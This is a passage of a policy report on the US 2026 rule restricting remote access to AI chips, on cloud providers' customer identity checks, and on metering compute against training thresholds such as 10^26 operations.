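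Whether a license is required depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, but BIS wants due diligence on "any" ownership. A shareholder in Shanghai with 5 percent of Pellworth would not make it a Chinese company. The operator might still have to identify and record that shareholder to rule out Chinese control, even though the stake is far below the 2024 proposal's 25 percent threshold. Careful operators will probably collect more ownership information than they need.

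### The chips in Johor

A case in Malaysia shows that an ownership check may reveal little about a new company, because its records contain little information. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, in 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

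Megaspeed has a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. YTL, a Malaysian group, owned the data center.

If that report is right, there were at least three layers between the building and the user. YTL's tenant was Speedmatrix, and Malaysia's company register listed Megaspeed, in Singapore, as Speedmatrix's parent. Alibaba would not have appeared in the ownership records, because it was a customer and did not need a stake in either company. An operator could have traced the shareholders correctly to Singapore and concluded that no Chinese company was involved.

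The evidence of Alibaba's role would have been in Speedmatrix's contracts, its payments, or the logs of who connected to the machines. A landlord that supplies space and electricity normally sees none of these. Malaysian officials visited data centers that Speedmatrix occupied, for what the trade ministry called routine monitoring. Such a visit can confirm that the chips are in the building, but not whether a company in Hangzhou is using them remotely.

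Under the new rule, supplying Alibaba through Speedmatrix would count as indirect access and, above the threshold, would need a license. It is less clear who would have to discover the arrangement. Speedmatrix would know about it but would also have the strongest reason to keep quiet. YTL could ask Speedmatrix, its tenant, to name its customers, but a tenant could lie, and Speedmatrix might reasonably object to giving its customer list to a company that could compete for the business.

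In November 2026, the United States added seven companies, including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, to its Entity List of foreign parties that generally cannot receive American technology without a license. Other companies could then act on the names alone. Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise every data center operator in the country not to host or serve the seven companies. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported on December 3 that the operator DayOne had dropped Speedmatrix.

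Checking customers against a public list requires hardly any information about the innocent ones. But someone has to investigate a company before it can be listed, and the owners of a blacklisted company can set up another under a new name. BIS wants data centers to do some of the investigating beforehand, which means questioning many innocent customers.

### The exemption for recommender systems

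The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies. These systems predict what each user will click on or buy, and use that to choose which products, videos or posts to show them. BIS's reason for the exemption is that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses of AI chips.

This is a large exemption. Alibaba runs some of the world's biggest online shops, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs video feeds for hundreds of millions of people. Both also develop large language models, and they can use the same kinds of chips for either purpose. A data center operator with Alibaba as a customer may therefore need a license, but it can't tell whether it does without knowing what Alibaba is running.

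BIS's summary of the rule does not specify any evidence that a data center must obtain before relying on the exemption. It requires due diligence on customers, particularly their ownership, but does not mention testing their software. Operators will probably start with a contract clause in which the customer promises to run only recommender systems. Such a clause costs little and intrudes on nobody, but it depends entirely on the customer's honesty.

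A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s in Johor, sign such a promise, and use all the chips for three months to recommend products to its shoppers. If it then switched 1,000 of them to training a language model, that would be enough to exceed the threshold, and the operator would need a license. But nothing in the operator's identity or usage data would have changed, because the customer, the number of chips and the monthly bill would all be the same.

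The operator might notice a change in its telemetry, such as the power draw or the traffic between machines. If its engineers examine these readings and see something that resembles language-model training, the operator may have "knowledge" and need a license. It can more plausibly deny knowing if they never look, at least until someone argues that it deliberately avoided the facts. An operator with cautious lawyers might monitor its customers intensively, while another might measure as little as possible. It would help if BIS said which approach it wants.

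Reading the customer's code and data would give a firmer answer about whether the exemption applies, but it would be much more intrusive. The data behind a recommender system records what people looked at, how long they stayed and what they bought. A data center that inspected this data would see the retailer's trade secrets and the habits of shoppers who have never heard of the data center. Neither intrusion seems proportionate when the purpose is to show that the workload is harmless.

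The boundary is also hard to draw. Many shops now have chatbots that answer questions and suggest products, and the model behind such a chatbot can be both a recommender and a language model. A retailer could describe the whole system as a commercial recommender, and BIS's examples do not show whether that description would be correct.

An operator can avoid these questions by applying for a license anyway, but it would then have to describe the intended use to BIS. A foreign government would be scrutinizing the customer instead of the operator doing so, so most Chinese retailers would presumably rather sign the promise.

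### Arguments over the rule

The main argument for the rule is consistency. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a license to receive advanced chips, and BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of that requirement. A model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns. BIS lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses of such a model. In a press release, BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

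This argument is sound but incomplete. If there is a good reason to keep a thousand chips from a company, it is odd to let the company use the same chips remotely. But as Heim and Egan noted, a provider keeps control of the chips it rents out. Renting to Chinese companies under supervision therefore gives the United States some visibility and leverage, which it loses if they move to Chinese chips. Whether the new rule keeps that leverage depends on how many licenses BIS grants.

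Industry lawyers have focused on deployments that predate the rule. Data center operators had two official opinions that renting out computing was not an export, and some relied on them in building their businesses. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. If BIS concludes that some of those deployments were already unlawful, operators could be liable for conduct they had thought was permitted.

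Guidance that BIS issued on May 31, 2026 had already made them uneasy. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad was still in force, even though it was not enforcing the diffusion rule. BIS let "bona fide operators of data centers" who were otherwise following the export regulations keep using their chips "until further notice". Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator.

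BIS also issued the November rule without first publishing a draft for comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster urges companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. An operator that is unsure whether its customers are counted together will probably have to decide whether to apply before BIS responds.

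The governments most affected have been cautious in public. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting companies about the rule's effects and did "not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would not allow itself to become a channel for evasion. Both governments have reason to be cautious, since BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

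The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. A Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers therefore needs a license for chips that Microsoft could bring into Malaysia without one, provided those conditions are met.

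Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and the new restrictions put projects there that rely on Chinese demand at risk, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Lenders had become nervous even before BIS released the rule. Three days earlier, on November 13, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) quoted banking executives as saying that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers in the country had stopped.

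## Verifying who the customer is

The 2024 proposal and the 2026 export rule both assume that a cloud provider can find out who its customers really are. A provider can often tell whether a passport matches a live photograph of the applicant. It is much harder to tell whether the applicant is acting for someone else, or whether the same person is still using the account six months later.

### Details and documents

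A check begins with the information the customer enters. Sending a code to an email address or charging a card shows the provider that the applicant controls the inbox or card, but not who the applicant is. Voci (2024), writing to the Commerce Department for the US Chamber of Commerce, says attackers avoid being traced by using tools such as prepaid cards, internet phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location by routing traffic through another computer.

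The provider therefore needs evidence from another source. It might compare the customer's name and address with a credit bureau's records, for example, though this works badly for people with no credit history, such as some 19-year-olds and recent immigrants.

AI companies have begun to check identity documents themselves, but for people who use finished models rather than people who rent chips. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that organizations would have to verify their identity to use advanced models on OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* currently requires applicants to photograph an original, unexpired government ID that shows a name, date of birth and portrait, and they may also have to take a selfie. OpenAI refuses scans, screenshots and digital IDs, presumably because an image file is easier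 to alter than a physical ID.

A good forgery can still pass an ID check, and so can a genuine document that its owner has lent or sold. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, which stops someone from using one passport to verify many accounts but not from paying other people to use theirs. In an OpenAI forum thread titled *Organization could not be verified*, one developer described a workaround in which a second account is invited into the organization and used for verification. The developer may have been honest, but the check established only that someone connected with the organization had an acceptable ID.

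### Owners and front companies

When the customer is a company, the provider also has to identify the people behind it. Suppose two founders each own 35 percent of Pellworth, the fictional Dublin company with 512 chips, and an investment fund owns the other 30 percent. Under the 2024 proposal, AWS would have identified the founders and then looked for individuals behind the fund, because a beneficial owner had to be an individual. If five partners own the fund equally, each has an indirect stake of 6 percent in Pellworth, well below the 25 percent threshold for beneficial ownership. But a partner who alone decides how the fund votes would control 30 percent and would count as a beneficial owner. AWS would have to ask whether any partner has that control, and would have little to check the answer against.

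The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), the trade body that complained about the proposal's scope, said that providers now rarely if ever ask about beneficial owners. It also expected customers to resist such questions, since many companies treat their ownership as a commercial secret.

Someone who wants to hide has simpler options than a fund. Five partners can take 20 percent each, so that none meets the ownership test. The provider then has to judge who has "substantial control", and the Department of Commerce was still asking what that term should mean when it published the proposal. Or the real customer can set up a front company with genuine registration papers and a director who has a genuine passport but takes instructions from someone not named in any of the documents. Under the proposal, providers were to ask for more information when the ordinary checks left them in doubt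 about a company, but a well-prepared front company would pass those checks without raising doubt.

When a cloud provider's customer is a reseller, the provider may identify it correctly and still not know who the users are. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), an industry panel that advises the White House, noted in *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) that resellers may not collect or keep their customers' identity or payment details. Some resellers are criminals themselves, such as "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to cybercriminals. According to *Bulletproof Defense*, guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued in November 2025, these hosts increasingly resell capacity that they have leased or stolen from legitimate cloud companies, and those companies may not know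 this is happening.

### After the account opens

The 2024 proposal would have required customers to tell their provider about new beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to confirm customers' information periodically, though the text did not say how often. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought full compliance would be practically impossible. Even an honest customer could easily forget to report a new owner. For example, founders who have just sold a third of their company are unlikely to think of telling their cloud provider while they are dealing with a bank, a tax office and several lawyers.

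Stolen accounts are a worse problem, because the thief poses as a customer who has passed every check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a "robust criminal market" for logins to cloud accounts, many of them dormant. Voci expects hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia to use such logins to pass as Americans. Asking for documents again would not reveal the theft if the real owner received the request and sent the same valid passport.

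The 2024 proposal called for an access log in every foreign customer's identity file. The log is the most intrusive item in the file and also the most useful against stolen accounts. If Pellworth's administrator always connects from Dublin and one night connects from another continent, either she is traveling or someone else has her password. But a provider can watch for strange logins without keeping years of login records in an identity file. According to the coalition, some providers already compare an account's use with its past behavior.

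### Customers who fail

The 2024 proposal let providers put unverified customers under "enhanced monitoring". A customer with inadequate identity documents could therefore be monitored more closely than a verified one, regardless of what either did with the machines.

Many people fail verification for mundane reasons. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum as ryanlldridge submitted a screenshot of an ID instead of a photograph of the card, and the organization could not try again. Another, in the thread about failed verifications, had a valid ID with a slightly old photo and lost the option to retry after two attempts. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result or give further details about it, though customers who fail keep their existing access. The company may also ask ordinary users for a government ID to confirm their eligibility for its services, and OpenAI's *Why am I being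 asked to verify my identity?* says that the company can make no exceptions.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a more lenient process, with several attempts and a form for requesting a review. The 2024 proposal also required some form of redress for legitimate customers, but it set no deadline, and a company that loses its servers mid-project may not be able to wait.

Other people lack the required information. The proposal required every foreign individual to give a street address or an Army or Fleet Post Office box. Those boxes serve the American military abroad, so they would be little help to a foreign programmer with no fixed address. Some people have the right papers but are afraid to show them. One person who briefed NSTAC warned that users under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their details would reach their own security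 police.

In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* reported complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the subscriber lost access because of Russian citizenship, despite living in New Zealand.

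### Finding out who is foreign

The 2024 proposal had a similar problem with passports, because it counted anyone located in the United States as a US person. An Irish passport doesn't show whether its holder lives in Boston. The provider could check the customer's IP address, but a VPN can make a computer in Minsk appear to be in Ohio.

NSTAC asked government agencies, companies and other organizations whether they could tell foreign users from domestic ones, and got no consistent answer. It concluded that companies cannot do this quickly and accurately.

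Suppose a provider gains 10,000 customers a year, of whom 2,000 are foreign. If it asks customers whether they are foreign and believes their answers, it has to verify about 2,000 people. But a foreign hacker will say he is American, so the provider will check honest foreigners and miss the hackers. If it tests every answer instead, it has to check all 10,000 customers, 8,000 of whom are American. NSTAC made the related point that extra requirements for foreigners give foreign attackers another reason to look American.

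The Internet Infrastructure Coalition concluded that the proposal would force providers to verify everyone, although Commerce's explanation said they had to verify only foreigners.

The text of the rule is less clear. If "reasonable due diligence" is enough for people who claim to be American, a billing address and phone number might be sufficient. But a later passage exempts an account from the other requirements if the provider "verifies" that the account's owners are American through the same procedures it uses for foreigners. On that reading, Americans have to go through the same check as foreigners before they are exempt.

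The coalition overstates its case, since a provider could reasonably argue for the lighter test. But because fines can reach $250,000 per violation, a cautious lawyer would probably recommend checking everybody. The coalition also argued that requiring checks on everybody would be unlawful, because the emergency-powers act behind the proposal covers only transactions in which a foreigner has some interest. Commerce never finished the rule, so no court has had to decide the question.

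Voci suggested checking only customers from "countries of concern", or at least exempting those from allied countries. This would spare many customers, including Germans and Canadians, from checks. But a provider would still have to find out which customers came from the listed countries, and those with something to hide would claim to come from somewhere else.

### Blogs, storage and VPNs

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also warned that people might have to identify themselves to start a blog, share family photos through online storage or use a VPN. Under the rule, however, a service counts as IaaS only if the customer can use it to run software that is "not predefined", a term the rule does not define.

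The blog is the weakest of these examples, because someone who writes on a blogging platform uses software that the platform has chosen and cannot install their own operating system or programs. Someone who rents a server and installs blogging software on it is an IaaS customer, but that is a different product. The coalition relied partly on comments from the Motion Picture Association, which had argued that web hosting and domain registration should count. That was a lobby group's reading, not Commerce's, and Commerce explicitly left out domain registration.

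Online storage for photos also seems to fall outside the text. The customer can put files there but cannot run programs.

The worry about VPNs is more serious, and Commerce caused it. Commerce wrote in its explanation that the definition covers proxy services, which pass a user's traffic through another computer, and NSTAC treats VPNs as a type of proxy. Yet VPN customers cannot normally run their own software on the provider's machines, so the text of the definition appears to exclude VPNs even though the explanation appears to include them. Commerce also wrote that the definition includes "all service offerings" in which a customer pays a third party for access to hardware that the customer does not control. Read literally, that removes the condition about software, so the definition would cover photo storage after all.

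Commerce could have clarified how it would treat VPNs in a sentence or two of a final rule. Its choice would have mattered because many people use VPNs to keep their identity private, including some who live under governments that punish dissent.

### What a check costs

The Department of Commerce estimated that an employee would take 20 minutes on average to identify a customer, verify the details and keep the record. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition put Commerce's estimate of the cost at $39 per check. It contrasted this with a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, which sells KYC software. Those banks spent $500 to $4,500 on a review, which took 31 to 210 days.

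These figures probably describe different tasks. Opening an ordinary bank account does not take 31 days. According to the coalition, nearly all the banks had KYC teams of 500 to 3,000 people, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. That is between about 0.7 and eight reviews per employee per month, so the teams were probably investigating large corporate clients. Commerce's figure of 20 minutes is plausible for checking a person with a passport and a phone, but much too short for checking Pellworth's investment fund.

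The two sides also disagreed about the number of firms. Commerce gave a range of 25 to 1,837, but admitted that most of the telecommunications resellers in that range probably do not resell cloud services. The coalition preferred the census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which has more than 17,000 firms. That category is a better match, though it must include some data processors that do not rent out machines.

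Commerce estimated the total cost at $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The upper figure is about $93,000 for each of the 1,837 firms. At the same average, 17,000 firms would pay about $1.6 billion a year. Commerce also assumed that each firm would open 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, which the coalition considered far too low for web hosts. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering and more than $1 million to set up a program.

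The coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the proposal, so it had an incentive to choose high numbers. But Commerce's low estimate implies that the whole industry could comply for roughly the cost of employing one or two engineers, which is hard to believe for a rule with such a broad definition.

### Whether checks reduce abuse

NSTAC found that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. Its briefers said that the most dangerous attackers are the best at faking or stealing an American identity, and that resellers hide the final user. Other attackers could move to foreign providers that ignore American investigators. Several briefers expected the checks to do more harm than good, partly because they would increase demand for stolen identities.

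Both the coalition and the Chamber of Commerce relied on this report, but it should be read with some caution. Executives from Amazon and the chipmaker Broadcom chaired the subcommittee behind it, and the members included people from Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The cloud companies know more than almost anyone about abuse of their services, but they would also have had to pay for the checks. The report's finding was about the 2021 order, which called for national identification numbers. The Commerce Department later dropped that requirement, which made the checks cheaper but probably no harder to cheat.

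NSTAC also had little data, and reported that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of ways to separate foreign abusers from domestic ones. Some officials told the committee that identity checks would make threats easier to monitor, while another admitted having no data on whether the checks would be useful. Some financial industry representatives thought even their own KYC rules were of limited use. Commerce, on the other side of the argument, said it lacked the data to quantify the proposal's benefits precisely.

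The finding is therefore an informed judgment by interested parties. It probably holds for skilled hackers, who have many ways around a check. It is less convincing for careless ones. Even a partly false customer record might help an investigator if it contains a real payment or IP address.

### Stored identity documents

The committee's briefers also predicted that breaches would expose more personal information if providers had to collect more of it. Two incidents in 2025 show how this can happen. In May, Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange that is legally required to identify its customers, said criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customer data, including images of government IDs. The theft affected nearly 70,000 people. In October, the chat platform Discord said an attack involving a customer-service contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000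 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages.

The 2024 proposal would have limited access to customer records to employees who needed to see them. That might not have stopped the Coinbase thieves, because support staff often need to see those records.

Anthropic says that Persona, an identity-checking company, stores users' IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. This keeps the images off Anthropic's own systems, but it also puts documents from many companies' customers in one place. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported that users may also have to provide a facial geometry template, a set of measurements of the face. If a template is stolen, the user can't replace their face as they could a passport. Anthropic told reporters that the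 requirement applied to a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, although its help page also mentions routine checks and access to certain capabilities.

Cloud providers would not necessarily have had to store passports under the 2024 proposal. They could keep either a copy of each document or a description of it. A note that an employee saw a valid Irish passport on a certain date would be worth much less to a thief than a scan. (Anonymous credentials, which let people prove a fact about themselves without showing the document, could reduce the risk further.)

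### A few very large customers

Most of these objections concern cheap, general-purpose hosting, and they are much weaker when the customer is renting a large number of AI chips. A $39 check costs about as much as eight months' rent on a server that brings in $5 a month. Pellworth's chips cost between $1.1 million and $2 million for four weeks, so even a $4,500 review would add less than half a percent to the bill. The delay could be more of a problem, because AWS takes reservations up to eight weeks ahead, which leaves time for a 31-day review but not for one that takes 210 days.

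Hackers also rely on speed in a way AI developers cannot. Voci cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move from the first computer they breached to others on the same network. Hackers can abandon a rented server the same day, but a developer has to keep hundreds or thousands of chips running for weeks and find a way to pay for them. A thief who reserved 512 chips through Pellworth's account would run up a charge of up to $2 million, which somebody at the 20-person company would notice.

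Document checks are less effective against front companies and resellers. A developer that can spend $50 million on chips can also afford good lawyers and a respectable-looking company in Singapore. If the reports about Megaspeed are right, checking its papers would not have revealed Alibaba's involvement. For large customers, money is better spent on finding out who pays for the machines and who uses them than on collecting more identity documents.

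Even the opponents of the 2024 proposal accepted that the amount of computing power matters. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for standards that took account of a service's computing power, and the Chamber of Commerce wanted separate rules for AI and for hacking. Under rules based on computing power, a provider could let Pellworth's founder open an account with an email address and a card, and ask who owned the company only when she tried to reserve 512 chips.

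## Measuring how much compute a customer uses

A provider that questions only its largest customers must first identify them. It can use its billing records to estimate how large a model each customer could have trained, but not to determine whether the customer trained one.

### From a bill to a training run

The size of a training run is the total number of operations that the chips carry out:

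operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

A provider can estimate how much compute a customer used by multiplying the number of chips, the time they were rented, their peak speed and their utilization. The bill shows the number of chips, their type and the time. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and the manufacturer publishes it. Utilization is the share of that speed that goes into useful calculation, which is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data and sometimes break down. The provider has to assume a figure for utilization, and Heim and Egan use 40 percent.

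The usual figure for the speed of Nvidia's H100 is about 989 trillion, or roughly 10^15, operations per second for 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's specifications list twice that, 1,979 trillion, but a footnote marks the figure as "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips half the multiplications and that developers seldom use in training.

An H100 running at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. That is equivalent to about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, or 49,000 for 60 days.

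In December 2023, Heim and Egan estimated the rental cost of such a run at $350 million or more, assuming $5 per chip-hour. At the median reserved price of $3.26 in Sarı's index, it would now cost about $229 million. At the $5.97 that IntuitionLabs lists for Amazon's prepaid blocks, it would cost $419 million. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 for chips rented on demand, but nobody could find 29,000 chips to rent on demand.

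A customer of this size would sign a long contract, and contract prices change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That would have raised the cost of the same training run of 10^26 operations from $119 million to $165 million. This is a good reason to set thresholds in operations rather than dollars. California's SB 1047 used both, and at the October price the run would only just have passed the bill's $100 million threshold.

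| Operations | H100 chip-hours | Rental cost at $3.26 | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $2.3 million | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $23 million | about 1 year |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $229 million | about 10 years |
| 10^27 | 700 million | $2.3 billion | about 100 years |

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to test the method. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China with the same peak speed in training but slower links between chips. At 40 percent utilization, that comes to 4 × 10^24 operations. A second estimate uses the model's size and training data, since training takes about six operations per weight in use for each token, or fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24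 operations. The estimate from chip-hours is about 20 percent too high, which is close enough for a threshold.

The estimate could easily have been less accurate. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A provider that knew this and based its estimate on the 8-bit speed would have arrived at 8 × 10^24 operations, more than double the true figure. A bill does not show whether a customer used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

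The provider also has to decide whether to make a best guess of a customer's compute use or calculate an upper limit. The upper limit assumes perfect utilization, which would let a customer reach 10^26 operations with 28 million chip-hours, at a cost of about $92 million. A provider that uses the upper limit would therefore start asking questions when a customer has spent well under half of what a provider using a best guess would allow.

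### Limits on capacity and limits on total operations

The 2026 export threshold of 12,000,000 TPP limits how fast a customer's chips could work at any one moment, however long the customer keeps them. The 10^26 threshold applies instead to the total amount of computation done over time.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 chips. This is consistent with BIS's use of Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. At a TPP of 21,000 the threshold would equal 571 chips, so the true number must be higher.

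At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and would take ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. The chips would be obsolete long before then. A company could therefore exceed the export threshold for its entire existence without coming near the threshold for reporting a training run.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million. If a Chinese company rented an equivalent cluster in Malaysia today, the cluster would have nearly three times the TPP allowed by the export threshold, while the training run would use about 3 percent of 10^26 operations. V3 was among the best openly available models of its time, so a government worried about Chinese competitors has a reason to prefer the capacity limit.

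A threshold of 760 H100s makes the list of customers to check much longer. The 29,000 chips needed for one run of 10^26 operations in 100 days could instead serve 38 customers who each rent 760. Each would pay about $6 million, compared with $229 million for the single large developer. Nobody seems to have published a count of customers who rent more than 760 H100s, but many more companies can afford $6 million than $229 million. Only customers with a parent in China or another listed country can bring a data center under the rule, but the operator has to establish which ones they are.

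BIS has changed its view of how much computing is a lot. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception in the January 2025 framework for "low amounts of compute", which let a recipient get chips totaling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice what BIS now calls significant. The two figures are not directly comparable, because companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries could not use the exception, but they show how widely judgments about what counts as a lot can differ.

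A capacity limit can also catch the wrong customer. Suppose a film studio rents 5,000 H100s for a weekend to render effects. It uses 240,000 chip-hours and pays about $780,000, and its capacity is more than six times the export threshold. Pellworth, the fictional Dublin company, uses more computing in total, 344,064 chip-hours over four weeks, but stays under the threshold because it never has more than 512 chips at once.

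Capacity limits have two practical advantages. A provider can apply one on the day the customer signs, without keeping a running total of use, and does not have to know what the chips are for. BIS says its rule is aimed at computing power that can be used for "training or running" advanced models, so it does not matter which the customer is doing.

A fixed capacity limit also becomes stricter as chips improve. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100 and H200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach the export threshold. If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, each new generation of chips will extend it to customers with fewer machines and, as the cost of computing falls, smaller budgets.

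### What metering reveals about customers

Metering is the least intrusive way to oversee AI computing. The provider can calculate a customer's compute use from three facts already on the invoice, without looking at the customer's code, data or model. Use of AI chips is particularly easy to measure because, as Heim and Egan note, providers do not usually divide one chip among several customers.

The provider can also ignore the totals of nearly all its customers. Heim and Egan's scheme issues warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so a customer would come to the provider's attention after about 35 million chip-hours, which would cost $114 million at $3.26 each. Pellworth's four weeks of use come to 0.5 percent of the threshold, so nobody at the provider would have to look at its total or pass it on.

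Even without metering, a provider would probably know which customers were near the threshold, because its sales staff would have negotiated orders that large and often designed a cluster for the customer. Meter readings are more useful as evidence, since a regulator can compare them with what the developer says about its model.

Metering can be even less intrusive if the government wants only trends. Heim and Egan suggest that Commerce collect figures every six months on how much computing power customers in each region have contracted for. A jump in one country's total might mean that developers there were dividing up large projects, or renting chips for small tasks to free their own for training. The figures would not include customers' names. In a country with only one or two big customers, however, the total would roughly reveal how much computing power they had contracted for.

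### Runs split between providers

Banks have long dealt with customers who stay just under a threshold. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so people began to split large deposits into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. Egan and Heim write that regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Banks then filed many more reports, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

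A training run is harder to split than a deposit, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but an AI developer can still split it by using several providers one after another. Suppose a developer rents 29,000 H100s from one provider for 33 days, saves the weights, copies them to a second provider and continues there, and then does the same with a third. The saved files might run to several terabytes, which a fast connection can transfer in hours. Each provider counts about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which is a third of the threshold and too few to trigger the 50 percent warning.

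A capacity limit would catch this developer on the first day, since 29,000 chips is 38 times the export threshold of 760. To avoid the limit, the developer would have to use far fewer chips at each provider, and the run would then take years or need a great many providers working together over slow connections. Using both kinds of limit therefore makes splitting much harder than using either alone. The capacity limit could be set far above the export threshold, at 10,000 chips for instance, and would affect few customers.

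Egan and Heim expect each provider to detect when one company is behind several accounts, which providers already try to do to stop customers from evading their terms. To do the same across providers, they want providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold, using cryptography that reveals only the names that appear on more than one provider's list.

It is hard to decide who counts as approaching the threshold. If providers compare only customers above 50 percent, they will miss the three-way split. If they start at 10 percent, they can detect a split among as many as ten providers, but the lists will include everyone who has spent at least about $23 million. That group is still small by the standards of cloud computing, but it would include many companies that have never tried to train a leading model.

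### Developers with their own chips

A developer that owns its data center receives no rental bill. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Meta and xAI have also built their own large clusters. A rule for cloud providers would therefore cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing, but not several of their main competitors.

Egan and Heim suggest that "compute provider" could include companies that use their own chips on this scale, but they leave the details to further research. The same formula would work for these companies because they already track chip-hours, at least to share the machines among their teams. But the developer would be measuring its own use, whereas when OpenAI rents from Microsoft or Oracle, the cloud company keeps its own record of the hours and has a financial reason to count them all.

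A government can at least locate the large private clusters. Heim and Egan cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run. Only a minority of these contained AI chips. Construction has grown greatly since then, but a building that uses as much power as a small town is still hard to hide. Inspecting private clusters would not involve customers, because the owner is the only user.

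### Reinforcement learning and inference

Thresholds such as 10^26 operations date from a time when developers did most of a model's training in one long run on a huge amount of text. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to favor what worked. In July 2025, xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the same scale as the first stage of training, on its own cluster of 200,000 chips.

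Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of work as inference. The chips doing this work don't need to exchange results as often as those in other parts of training, so a developer can spread it across several data centers and providers. Each provider's bill still includes every chip-hour it supplied, but doesn't show which hours were used for which model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. However, the law doesn't give providers a way to check a developer's total.

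Inference causes the opposite error. A company that runs a popular chatbot on 3,000 H100s would pass 70 million chip-hours in less than three years without training anything. Even at a leading developer, final training runs account for less than half of spending on compute. Heim and Egan accept that total usage is only a "first filter" for finding large users.

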